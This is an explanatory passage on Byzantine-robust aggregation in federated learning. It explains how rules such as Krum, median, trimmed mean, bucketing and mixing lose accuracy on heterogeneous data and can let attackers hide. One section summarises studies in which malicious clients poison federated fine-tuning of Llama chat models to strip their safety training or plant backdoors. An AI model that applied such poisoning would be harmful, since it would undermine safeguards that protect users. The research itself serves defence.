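Bao and He study label skew, in which clients hold different mixtures of classes but each class looks the same on every client. A client's expected gradient is then an average of the per-class gradients, weighted by the client's class proportions. Apart from sampling noise, a client with 60% cats, 30% trucks and 10% frogs sends 0.6 of the cat gradient plus 0.3 of the truck gradient plus 0.1 of the frog gradient. If the server keeps rejecting the clients that hold frogs, the frog gradient hardly ever reaches the model.

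Bao and He illustrate an extreme case in which the honest gradients form two clusters, each from a single class. The rules they compare choose the larger cluster, so a model trained this way would assign every input to that cluster's class.

### Why larger batches do not help

Bao and He split an honest client's distance from the overall average into two parts. The first is sampling noise, the difference between the gradient on the examples the client happened to draw and the client's expected gradient. The second is the difference between the client's expected gradient and the average over all clients, which exists because their data differs.

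For two honest clients picked at random, the two parts add up:

expected squared distance between the updates ≤ 2σ²/B + 2G²

Here σ² bounds the variance of a gradient computed from one example, B is the batch size and G² measures heterogeneity. If σ² = 100 and G² = 1, the bound is 202 with a batch of one example, 4 with 100 examples and 2.02 with 10,000. It never falls below 2, however large the batch, because only the first term contains B.

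Karimireddy and colleagues point to experiments in which robust rules can do badly without attackers, even with IID data, if each client computes its gradient on a single example. Larger batches easily solve this. When the clients hold different classes, larger batches do not make their gradients more alike, and performance still drops a lot.

Larger batches may make a rule reject the same clients more consistently. With small batches, noise makes the groups' updates overlap, so a client from the smaller group sometimes looks typical by chance. Larger batches reduce the noise, so the groups separate and this happens less often.

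### How much accuracy the rules lose

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 workers and no attackers. They made the data imbalanced, so that each successive digit had only a fraction of the images of the one before. The model reached these test accuracies:

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
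| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |

With IID data, all the rules do about as well as averaging. With non-IID data, averaging loses almost nothing, while the three robust rules lose 9 to 18 points. Centred clipping, which shortens updates instead of discarding them, scored 98.78%.

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, scores below 90% correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. This implies that the test images were imbalanced too, since a model that recognised only three of ten equally common digits would score at most about 30%. If each digit had 45% as many images as the one before, for example, a model could score about 80% by recognising the two most common digits and failing on the other eight, or about 91% by recognising the three most common.

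This experiment dates from 2020 and uses an easy dataset. Bao and He ran a similar test on harder data, also without attackers. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and gave each client only a few classes. The tests on image datasets had 100 clients with f = 16, and those on AG-News had 160 clients with f = 60.

They also measured the damage to individual classes. For each class they compared the model's recall, the share of that class's examples that it labels correctly, with the recall of a model trained by plain averaging. They then reported the largest drop for any class, which the table gives in percentage points after each accuracy:

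| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.7% | 70.2% | 88.3% |
| Krum | 42.4% (93.9) | 32.6% (80.8) | 65.6% (89.9) |
| Median of each parameter | 64.7% (75.4) | 19.7% (81.4) | 82.9% (10.3) |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7% (72.3) | 29.8% (79.2) | 87.0% (5.4) |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3% (20.1) | 69.7% (9.4) | 88.0% (5.3) |
| Geometric median | 90.2% (6.1) | 69.9% (4.1) | 88.3% (0.5) |

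Krum loses much more accuracy on MNIST here than in the 2020 experiment. This is probably because the digits are about equally common, so each digit the model fails to learn lowers accuracy by about ten points.

The dimension-based rules do worst on CIFAR-10, where the median scores less than 20% on a task with ten classes. This is probably for the same reason that the median left the model unchanged in the earlier example, where three clients each raised a different parameter. If 20 of the 100 clients hold images of frogs and send 1 for a parameter that matters only for frogs, while the other 80 send 0, the average is 0.2. The trimmed mean with f = 16 returns about 0.06, and the median returns 0.

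On MNIST, Multi-Krum lowers overall accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it lowers recall for one digit by 20.1 points. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so a 20-point loss on one digit lowers overall accuracy by only about 2 points, and small gains on other digits can offset part of that.

The geometric median lost 16 points in the 2020 test but at most half a point in Bao and He's. Bao and He attribute their result to the geometric median giving every update a positive weight, so that it never drops a client entirely. But that weight can be tiny, as in the seven-client example, where clients 6 and 7 get 0.6% each because the other five are so close together. When honest updates are spread widely in many directions, none is much closer to the centre than the rest, so the weights are nearly equal. The 2020 experiment probably had a tight majority because its digits were imbalanced,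 whereas no class dominated Bao and He's data.

More recently, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) also found large losses without attackers when they trained a deeper network on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, that under severe heterogeneity honest updates may already look like outliers. The survey has no new experiments of this kind.

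### The cost of expecting attackers

Much of this loss depends on f, because a rule configured to withstand f Byzantine clients drops honest updates or values when the actual number, b, is smaller.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, studied the case b = 0. They proved that the worst-case error of robust rules without attackers grows with the number of attackers the rules can tolerate. Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to every b up to f. If a rule can withstand f Byzantine clients and b are present, its robustness coefficient is at least

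f / (n − b − f)

When b = f, this is the floor f/(n − 2f) from the previous section. With no attackers, it is f/(n − f), which is still above zero.

The proof for b = 0 uses the same kind of example as the proof of that floor. If f clients send 1 and the other n − f send 0, the rule has to return 0, but if everyone is honest, the right answer is f/n. The squared error is (f/n)² and the spread of the updates is (f/n)·(1 − f/n), so the ratio of error to spread is f/(n − f).

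The seven-client example nearly matches this case. For seven clients and f = 2, the floor is 2/5, or 0.40. If clients 6 and 7 are honest clinics, Krum's squared error is 4 and the spread of all seven updates is about 10.04, a ratio of about 0.40. No rule that withstands two attackers among seven clients can guarantee a lower ratio when nobody attacks.

The error can also persist through training. Chen and colleagues show that for some losses the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient does not settle below f·G²/(n − b − f), unless the model never moves from its starting point. With 16 clients, f = 4 and no attackers, this lower limit is a third of G². A server that knew there were no attackers could avoid this error by averaging, so the error comes entirely from guarding against them.

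To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 16 clients with Dirichlet splits and trained with the trimmed mean. With no attackers, the accuracy was:

| f | α = 0.1 (very uneven) | α = 1 | α = 10 (nearly even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 65.6% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 77.1% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 75.0% | 77.9% |

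With f = 7, the server keeps only two of the 16 values for each parameter. When the clients hold similar data, accuracy falls by just over two points, because almost any two honest values represent the rest well. On the most uneven split, accuracy falls by 22 points, and by more than 12 even with f = 2.

Setting f too low is usually worse. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is then unbounded. When four of the 16 clients sent random noise and the server set f = 3, accuracy was between 11% and 26%, depending on how evenly the data was split. With f = 4, accuracy rose to 54.6% on the most uneven split and 75.8% on the most even one.

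On the most uneven split, the trimmed mean with f = 4 gave higher accuracy with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). It drops eight values per parameter in both cases. When the attackers send extreme noise, four of those values are theirs, so the server drops only four honest ones. This probably explains the difference, although accuracy on the two more even splits was higher without attackers.

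Chen and colleagues recommend never underestimating the number of attackers and overestimating it as little as possible. How much caution is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose there are either no attackers or four that send noise, and only accuracy matters. Then f = 4 does better on average than f = 0 if the chance of an attack is above about 3% on the nearly even split, or about 28% on the most uneven split. These thresholds apply only to this kind of attack, and a more skilful attacker would reduce the benefit of f = 4.

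The seven-client example shows the same trade-off. With f = 1, the trimmed mean drops one −6 and the 1.2 and returns −0.44 for the first parameter. If clients 6 and 7 are clinics, −0.44 has the right sign and is much better than the 0.9 returned with f = 2. If they are attackers, setting f = 1 lets them control the direction of the update.

Uneven data also limits how large f can usefully be. Bao and He argue that the honest holders of each class must outnumber the Byzantine clients, since otherwise the Byzantine clients could form a cluster that replaces the class. If 100 clients each hold a single class, with ten clients per class, this condition allows at most four Byzantine clients, whereas the usual requirement of an honest majority overall allows 49.

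### Who bears the loss

Researchers cannot tell from a drop in overall accuracy which clients or classes lost accuracy. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found that only two evaluated clients separately. They recommend reporting accuracy for each client and each class, and Dang and colleagues also call for reporting disparities between clients.

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer, treating 300 writers as clients. Without an attack, the shared model reached 82% accuracy. Individual clients' accuracies clustered around that figure but varied a lot. When 60 of the clients attacked, overall accuracy fell to 66%, and most clients were below even that.

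They also measured accuracy by class on CIFAR-10. With equal numbers of images per class and no attack, the model reached 70.8%. They then removed 90% of the training images from every class except one. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, to 68%, but it now differed widely between classes. The common class reached 86.2% and the average over all ten classes was 52%, so the nine rarer classes averaged about 48%.

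These results show that overall accuracy can be misleading, but they don't show that the trimmed mean caused the differences, because Khan and colleagues did not run plain averaging in the same setting. A model trained on 500 images of a class will usually recognise it less well than one trained on 5,000, whatever rule the server uses, and some people's handwriting is harder to read. Isolating the rule's effect requires subtracting the result for plain averaging, as Bao and He did for classes. The largest drops they found on the image datasets were 70 points or more for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which is better evidence that these rules can make a model fail on whole classes.

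Neither experiment counted how often the server rejected particular clients, but *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), a study of backdoors, did. In its main image experiment, the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, as trucks. This is hard to defend against because an honest client might also have pictures of these planes.

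To see what happens to honest clients whose data differ from the majority's, Wang and colleagues divided the plane pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, out of 200 clients in all. The server drew ten clients per round, and Krum never selected an update from the ten honest clients with plane pictures. If it had selected all clients equally often, those ten would have supplied about 5% of the selected updates.

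Multi-Krum sometimes accepted the plane-holders' updates, but only in rounds where several plane-holders took part. This fits its scoring rule, which selects the updates with the lowest scores and gives an unusual update a lower score if a similar one is nearby. If the server draws ten of the 200 clients at random, at least two of the ten plane-holders take part in about 8% of rounds, and exactly one takes part in about 33%.

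The study is limited evidence about training without attackers, because the attacker took part in one round in ten and Wang and colleagues tracked only one kind of unusual data. However, Krum still rejected every honest client with plane pictures in the rounds without the attacker.

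## How does diversity among honest clients help an attacker hide?

Krum rejected the honest clients with plane pictures because their updates looked unusual. Diversity among honest clients also makes harmful updates look ordinary, which undermines the third premise behind these defences, that a harmful update lies far from the honest ones.

### Room inside the honest scatter

Suppose five honest clients and two attackers each send one value for a parameter, and both attackers send the lowest value that any honest client sent. The table compares a group of similar honest clients with a group whose values are ten times as spread out:

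| | Similar clients | Diverse clients |
|---|---|---|
| Honest values | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Value from each attacker | 0.8 | −1 |
| Honest average | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average of all seven | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Median; trimmed mean with f = 2 | 0.9 | 0 |

The attackers have little effect when the honest clients are similar. When the honest clients are diverse, the attackers more than halve the plain average and reduce the trimmed mean to zero, even though they send only values that an honest client also sent. The trimmed mean does worse than the plain average because it drops the two highest values, both of which came from honest clients. A stricter rule would not help, since it would also exclude the honest client that sent −1.

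Whole updates leave similar room. Without sampling noise, two honest updates are on average 2G² apart in squared distance, if G² is their actual spread and not just a bound on it. For an update at a distance r from the honest average, the average squared distance to the honest updates is

G² + r²

An update with r below G is therefore closer to the honest clients, on average, than they are to one another. If the honest average is shorter than G, some of these ordinary-looking updates point against it and would make the model worse. Such updates become more likely late in training, when the average gradient shrinks but the differences between clients remain.

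Tripathi and colleagues make the same point about dimension-based rules. When clients hold different data, honest values already vary almost as much as the rule allows, which leaves little margin for catching attacks. Their own defence, SpectralKrum, learns the directions in which recent combined updates moved the model, and treats an update as suspicious if much of it lies outside those directions. On very uneven data, it was competitive against attacks that pushed the model in unusual directions, but it had no consistent advantage over simpler rules when malicious updates resembled honest ones, as they did in label flipping. A client with wrong labels may not stand out among honest clients that each hold only a few classes, even though label flipping is supposed to be easy to spot.

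Tests of a detector called FLDetector show how completely this margin can disappear. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates keep departing from the prediction. Khan and colleagues found that it caught every malicious client and removed no honest ones on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On the FEMNIST handwriting data, it caught no malicious clients. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to the greater distances between honest updates, but FEMNIST is also a harder task, with 62 classes instead of ten, so heterogeneity may not be the only cause.

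### Small shifts add up

An attacker who has to stay within the spread of honest updates can do only limited damage in one round, but training lasts for hundreds or thousands of rounds. If the attacker shifts the combined update in the same direction every round, the shifts add up instead of partly cancelling as random errors do.

Suppose the random error in one parameter has a standard deviation of s per round. Attackers shift the parameter by s/10 per round, which is too little to notice in any single round. After T rounds, the random errors add up to about s·√T and the shifts to T·s/10. Both equal 10s after 100 rounds. After 2,500 rounds, the random error is about 50s and the shift is 250s.

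As an attack shifts a real model, the honest clients' updates point back toward the best model, so training may settle where the two effects balance. If the loss is nearly flat, that point can be far from the best model. Karimireddy and colleagues report that such attacks can eventually make training diverge, and that they defeated most earlier robust rules even on IID data. Larger batches reduce the differences among honest updates that hide an attack, but cannot eliminate them when the data is non-IID.

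Fewer rounds give a bias less time to build up. Khan and colleagues describe an attack on a model of handwritten digits that lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With FedAvg, which needed only 50 rounds, the attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but Khan and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the shorter time the attackers had.

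### Accuracy under attack as the data becomes less even

Khan and colleagues also measured the effect of heterogeneity directly. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and changed only how they divided the data. They used either the Dirichlet split or a method that put the clients into ten groups, gave each group a larger share of one class, and divided each group's data among its members at random.

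| Split | No attack | Under attack | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |
| Groups, nearly even | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Groups, very uneven | 84% | 75% | 9 |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the trimmed mean's accuracy by 21 points under attack but by only two points without one, so a test without attackers would overstate how well it copes with uneven data. A stronger attack brought accuracy down to 51% at α = 0.1.

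The grouped split loses more accuracy than the Dirichlet split when nobody attacks, but much less under attack. Khan and colleagues explain that clients within a group hold similar data, so each honest update has others like it nearby. The Dirichlet split scatters the honest updates more widely, which makes a malicious update harder to tell apart from them. It also gives clients very different amounts of data, which may account for part of the gap.

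These figures are for attackers who know which rule the server uses and can see the honest clients' gradients, as Khan and colleagues assume by default.

### When the attackers copy an honest client

The clearest case of hiding involves no unusual update at all. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. In every round, all five sent an exact copy of one honest worker's update. The test accuracies were:

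| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |

The copied update comes from a client that trained on real data and followed the protocol, so any filter that rejects the copies for their content must also reject the original. The copies do harm because they make the server count one client's data six times.

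Copying an honest client's update does little harm on IID data, because all honest updates are about equally good. On non-IID data, plain averaging limits the damage because the result moves only a fifth of the way from the honest average toward the copied update.

Krum does much worse because it selects updates with close neighbours. With 25 workers and f = 5, each update's score covers its 18 nearest neighbours. The copied update and its five copies each have five neighbours at distance zero, so only 13 distances add to each of their scores. If the other updates are all about equally far apart, Krum selects one of these six every round and the model learns from a single worker's data.

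The copies can also change which side holds the median. If eight of the 20 honest workers are on one side and the attacker copies one of them, the five copies give that side 13 of the 25 values.

A server could discard exact duplicates or, as FoolsGold does, give similar updates less weight, but the second method also penalises honest clients with similar data.

The experiment also gives the attackers knowledge they would rarely have, because clients normally send their updates only to the server. But a similar imbalance could arise by accident, for example if a hospital group joined a federation through six sites that all trained on the same pooled records.

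### Federated language models

Most of these experiments use small image models. Federated learning can also fine-tune a large language model, which means adapting one that has already been trained. Clients usually keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of added ones, a technique known as LoRA, so their updates are much smaller than if they trained the whole model. The updates are still large, however, and honest ones vary because people write about very different things. *FedLNS* (2026) gives both as reasons why malicious updates are hard to detect.

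Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested whether malicious clients could undo a chat model's safety training. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with ten clients, three of which trained on examples of harmful answers. An automated judge rated 66% of the model's responses to harmful requests as safe when nobody attacked and 26% after an attack on plain averaging. Under attack, the figure was 24% with the median, 26% with the trimmed mean and 28% with Krum.

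Ye and colleagues think the rules failed because honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer requests directly and in detail. The two groups differ in which requests they answer, but this may barely affect the distance between their updates. In another run, the honest clients drew their texts from three different collections. Honest and malicious clients did not form separate clusters by update similarity, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

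Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the test with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and more defences. Again three of the ten clients were malicious. The honest clients trained on one of two collections of real conversations with chatbots, and the table gives the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge rated safe:

| Rule | Honest clients use LMSYS-Chat | Honest clients use WildChat |
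|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attackers | 75.8% | 53.9% |
| Plain average | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| FoolsGold | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| FLAME | 18.5% | 6.0% |

None of the rules brings the model close to the safety level it has without attackers, and on WildChat all four do slightly worse than plain averaging.

The set-up put the rules at a disadvantage, though, because both teams drew only three of the ten clients in each round. Krum's original guarantee needs at least five clients to withstand one attacker, so it did not apply in any round with an attacker. In about 18% of rounds, attackers made up at least two of the three clients, and no majority rule could have helped. All the honest clients in the table's runs also used the same collection, so the results reflect how closely harmful updates resemble honest ones more than they reflect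 differences among honest clients.

The best evidence on the effect of diversity itself comes from *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024). All 15 clients took part in every round. A defence combining clipping with clustering worked when the honest clients all had medical questions or all had maths questions, but failed when half had medical questions and half had maths questions. The median and geometric median failed in all three cases.

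The rules do better at classifying text, although Multi-Krum still tends to trail. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, fine-tuned two small language models to label news stories and questions by topic while some clients attacked. Multi-Krum had the lowest accuracy of four defences in all four combinations of model and dataset, 2 to 7 points behind the best, which was the team's own method. They compared the defences only with one another, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from attackers that Multi-Krum let through and how much from honest updates that it dropped.

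The results in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) are more encouraging. The trimmed mean protected the language model RoBERTa-large fairly well on non-IID data. The worst attacks lowered accuracy by about 1% on judging whether a film review is positive, and by 7–8% on two other tasks. The paper's method estimates gradients from loss values alone, so the result may not apply to ordinary updates.

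*SafeLM* (2026) reports that Krum cut the success rate of a backdoor from 91.3% to 23.4%, with less than a percentage point of accuracy lost on normal inputs. The backdoor still worked that often even though it used a fixed trigger, which probably makes the malicious updates easier to recognise.

### How far to trust the published tests

Many papers report much better results for these defences, often from tests in which attackers can't hide easily. In Khan and colleagues' survey, around 30% of the papers used only MNIST, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or reversed labels. When Khan and colleagues trained with FedAvg and 20% of clients were malicious, the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST could therefore make a defence look robust only because the dataset is easy.

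Simple attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. When Khan and colleagues designed an attack specifically to get past FLDetector, at least some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one of the combinations of dataset, algorithm and number of attackers they tried. The detector often removed honest clients as well.

Other common choices make the defences look worse than they would be in practice. About 40% of the surveyed papers trained with FedSGD, which gives an attack many more rounds to build up. Attackers that see every honest update are stronger than most real ones would be, and it is unrealistic for 20% of a phone network to be malicious. Only 24% of the papers tested the cross-device setting. Drawing three clients per round, as in the language-model tests, also makes the defences look worse because it leaves the rules without the honest majority they need.

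How the experimenter divides the data can shift the result in either direction. Dang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report both how they split the data and a measure of how much the clients' data differ. The term "non-IID" alone covers both of Khan and colleagues' Dirichlet splits, on which the same rule scored 80% and 59% under the same attack.

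## Can the rules be repaired by mixing or clipping updates first?

When honest clients hold different data, the rules may return an update that represents few clients besides its sender, or they may leave out the same clients round after round. Most proposed repairs keep the rule but first change the updates to make them vary less. This works fairly well against the first failure. The second is harder to fix, because a step that gives unusual honest clients more influence usually gives attackers more influence too.

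### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which adds a step before the rule:

1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into groups of s, the buckets.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies the rule to the bucket averages.

An average of several honest updates varies less than a single one. If the expected squared distance between two honest updates is at most ρ², the expected squared distance between the averages of two all-honest buckets of size s is at most ρ²/s. The shuffle also gives every honest client the same chance of landing in any bucket, so no client is systematically left out of the averages.

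This fixes the example of the 21 workers, eleven of whom hold −1 and ten +1. The median alone returns −1, although the mean is about −0.05. With s = 2, the server forms ten pairs and one bucket with a single worker. About half the pairs contain one −1 and one +1 and so average 0, and the median of the eleven bucket averages is 0 in more than 99.9% of rounds.

But one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can rise by a factor of s. With seven clients and s = 2, there are three pairs and one single, and the attackers, clients 6 and 7, end up in the same pair in only one shuffle out of seven. In the other six, two of the four buckets are contaminated. For example, if the buckets are clients 1 and 6, clients 2 and 7, clients 3 and 4, and client 5 alone, their averages for the first parameter are −2.5, −2.4, 0.95 and 0.9. The median is −0.75, compared with 0.9 without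 bucketing.

If clients 6 and 7 are mountain clinics, −0.75 is a great improvement because the right answer is −1, but if they are attackers, bucketing has let them reverse the update. The server cannot distinguish these cases, so bucketing has only moved the result toward the plain average.

The theory rules out this choice of s. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their guarantee for the largest s that keeps the share of contaminated buckets within the rule's limit. That limit is one half for the two medians, so with two attackers among seven clients s must be 1, which means no bucketing. With 20% attackers s can be 2. Their limit for Krum is a quarter, so with 20% attackers s must again be 1.

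Even when bucketing is allowed, it may not restore a minority's influence on the result. If four of 20 clients send 1 and the rest send 0, at most four of the ten pairs have an average above 0, so the median of those averages is still 0.

In experiments with s = 2, bucketing recovered much of the accuracy that the rules had lost on unevenly split handwritten digits. The table covers the two tests described earlier, one without attackers and one in which five of 25 workers copied an honest worker:

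| Rule | No attackers, alone | No attackers, bucketing | Copying attack, alone | Copying attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Only the geometric median comes close to plain averaging, which scores about 98.7% in the first test and 92.7% in the second. Krum still uses one bucket per round, which means two clients instead of one.

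Bucketing does worse as attackers become more common. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that buckets of two reduce the share of attackers that a median can withstand in the worst case from a half to a quarter. In their test with 20 clients, every rule they combined with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, while the same rules without bucketing withstood at least six.

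### Nearest neighbour mixing

Nearest neighbour mixing also averages updates before the rule runs, but it groups them by distance instead of at random. Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then apply the rule to these averages. Finding the neighbours requires computing the distance between every pair of updates, about as much work as Krum.

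Mixing reduces the error in an earlier example, where ten honest clients send −1, ten send 1 and one attacker sends 1. Without mixing, the median and Krum both return 1, although the honest average is 0. With f = 1, mixing averages each value with its 19 nearest neighbours. For a client at 1, the average covers eleven 1s and nine −1s, which gives 0.1. For a client at −1, it covers ten of each, which gives 0. After mixing, the median and Krum return 0.1, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.01.

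In the seven-client example with f = 2, mixing replaces each update with the average of the five updates nearest to it, including itself. For each of clients 1 to 5, these are the updates from clients 1 to 5, so all five become (1, 1). For client 6, they are the updates from clients 6, 7, 3, 5 and 1, which average (−1.86, 0.96), and client 7 gets the same result. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all return (1, 1) when applied to the mixed updates.

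Mixing therefore leaves the two clinics with even less influence than before, since the trimmed mean and the median of each parameter returned 0.9 for the first parameter without it. This happens because the nearest n − f updates can leave out any group of f clients. Larger minorities regain some influence, but mixing in effect counts them as if f of their members were missing. Suppose 12 of 20 clients send 0, eight send 1 and f = 4. Each client at 0 averages the 12 updates at 0 with four of the eight at 1, which gives 0.25. The median rises from 0 to 0.25, while the true average is 0.4.

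Mixing updates first keeps the rule from picking an unrepresentative one, but a minority of f or fewer clients is still outvoted. This is deliberate, since a rule that withstands f attackers has to be able to ignore any f clients.

### What the mixing guarantee gains

If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, the largest ratio of its squared error to the spread of the honest updates, then Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing followed by the rule has a coefficient of at most

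8f(κ + 1) / (n − f)

This shrinks toward zero as attackers become rarer, whereas the coefficients of Krum and the medians alone do not. That is why they call the combination optimal. The constant 8 is large, however. For 20 clients, the formula changes the best bounds on κ as follows:

| Rule | f = 1, alone | f = 1, with mixing | f = 4, alone | f = 4, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
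| Median of each parameter; geometric median | 4.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 16.2 |
| Krum | 6.2 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 17.5 |

With one attacker, mixing halves the bounds for Krum and the medians. With four, it more than doubles them. Wang and colleagues give the exact condition, which follows from requiring the new bound to be smaller than κ:

f/n < κ / (8 + 9κ)

The right-hand side is below one ninth for every κ. In a group of 20, the condition holds for Krum and the medians with one attacker but not with two.

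The condition compares two upper bounds, so it does not show that mixing does harm when more than one ninth of clients are attackers. In practice, mixing helps at much higher shares. In Wang and colleagues' own test, rules combined with mixing stayed accurate with nine attackers among 20 clients, while the same rules alone got worse beyond six. That test used one type of attack and moderately uneven data. With 30% attackers, mixing helped until about 60% of the training data was sorted by class, and the combinations failed when more than 80% was.

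Mixing also doesn't remove the penalty for overestimating the number of attackers. Chen and colleagues extended the guarantee to a server that sets f above the true number of attackers b, with a bound of 12f(κ + 1)/(n − b). With f = 4 and no attackers among 20 clients, the bound is 2.4(κ + 1), well above zero.

### Mixing and bucketing under five attacks

Allouah and colleagues compared the two repairs on handwritten digits with a very uneven split (α = 0.1). Four of the 17 clients were Byzantine. They ran five attacks against each combination, and the table gives the accuracy under the most damaging one. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

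| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy. The theory does not explain the gain for the trimmed mean, whose proved bound gets worse with mixing even when attackers are rare. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might account for it. The reported accuracies are the highest reached at any point in training. A server without test data could not identify that point, and the final models may have been worse.

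The median and the trimmed mean have identical scores with bucketing because buckets of two turn 17 clients into nine inputs, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median.

Bucketing made the geometric median worse mainly under an attack called A Little Is Enough, in which the attackers send the honest average shifted in every parameter by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation. Under this attack, the geometric median scored 92.0% alone, 81.3% with mixing and 39.8% with bucketing. Under label flipping, it scored highest with bucketing.

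These results look much worse for bucketing than those of Karimireddy and colleagues, who found that it improved almost every rule under five attacks. Allouah and colleagues tuned the strength of two of the attacks to do the most damage, and had slightly more attackers. As many as four of their nine buckets could be contaminated, compared with five of 13 in the earlier experiments. Allouah and colleagues also attribute the poor results to the shuffle, which makes honest inputs more alike on average but may not do so in an unlucky round. An attacker who takes part in every round will benefit from those rounds.

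### Averaging a client's gradients over time

Clients can reduce the sampling noise in their updates themselves by sending momentum, the running average of gradients mentioned earlier:

m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · g

Here g is the new gradient and β is a number below 1, often 0.9. The result is roughly an average over the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, or ten rounds for β = 0.9. If the sampling errors are independent from round to round, their variance falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for β = 0.9.

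Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that when all honest clients sample the same data, their momentums become more similar as training goes on, which makes it harder for attackers to go unnoticed. However, momentum averages in gradients from older versions of the model, so it drifts away from the current gradient.

In an earlier example with non-IID data, the bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates was 4, of which 2 came from sampling noise and 2 from heterogeneity. Momentum with β = 0.9 lowers the bound to about 2.1, and no value of β brings it below 2. Like a larger batch, momentum reduces only the sampling noise, so it addresses neither failure when the clients' data differ.

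Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them Byzantine, each taking ten local steps per round. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, momentum raised the accuracy of the median with mixing from 57.8% to 80.6% on IID data. On a very uneven split (α = 0.1), it raised accuracy only from 11.7% to 15.9%, which is hardly better than guessing among ten classes. On the same split with no attackers, momentum lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 75.3% to 69.9%.

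A client's momentum is useful only if the client has a recent history of updates. A hospital that reports every round has that history, but a phone that takes part in eight rounds out of 5,000 does not.

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum, which reduces differences within a client, with bucketing, which reduces differences between clients. They tested this on digit data split unevenly among 25 workers, five of them attackers. Momentum alone was not enough against the two attacks that hide within the normal variation among honest updates, but the combination did much better. With both, the geometric median came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

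They also proved that the combination can reach the exact optimum if the model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero at the same model, so an attacker's update stands out near the end of training. The condition is strict, because the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean must be less than 1/(60cδ) times the squared length of that mean, where δ is the share of attackers and c is a constant that depends on the rule. If c is 1 and 20% of clients are attackers, the limit is 1/12 of the squared length.

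### Shortening updates instead of dropping them

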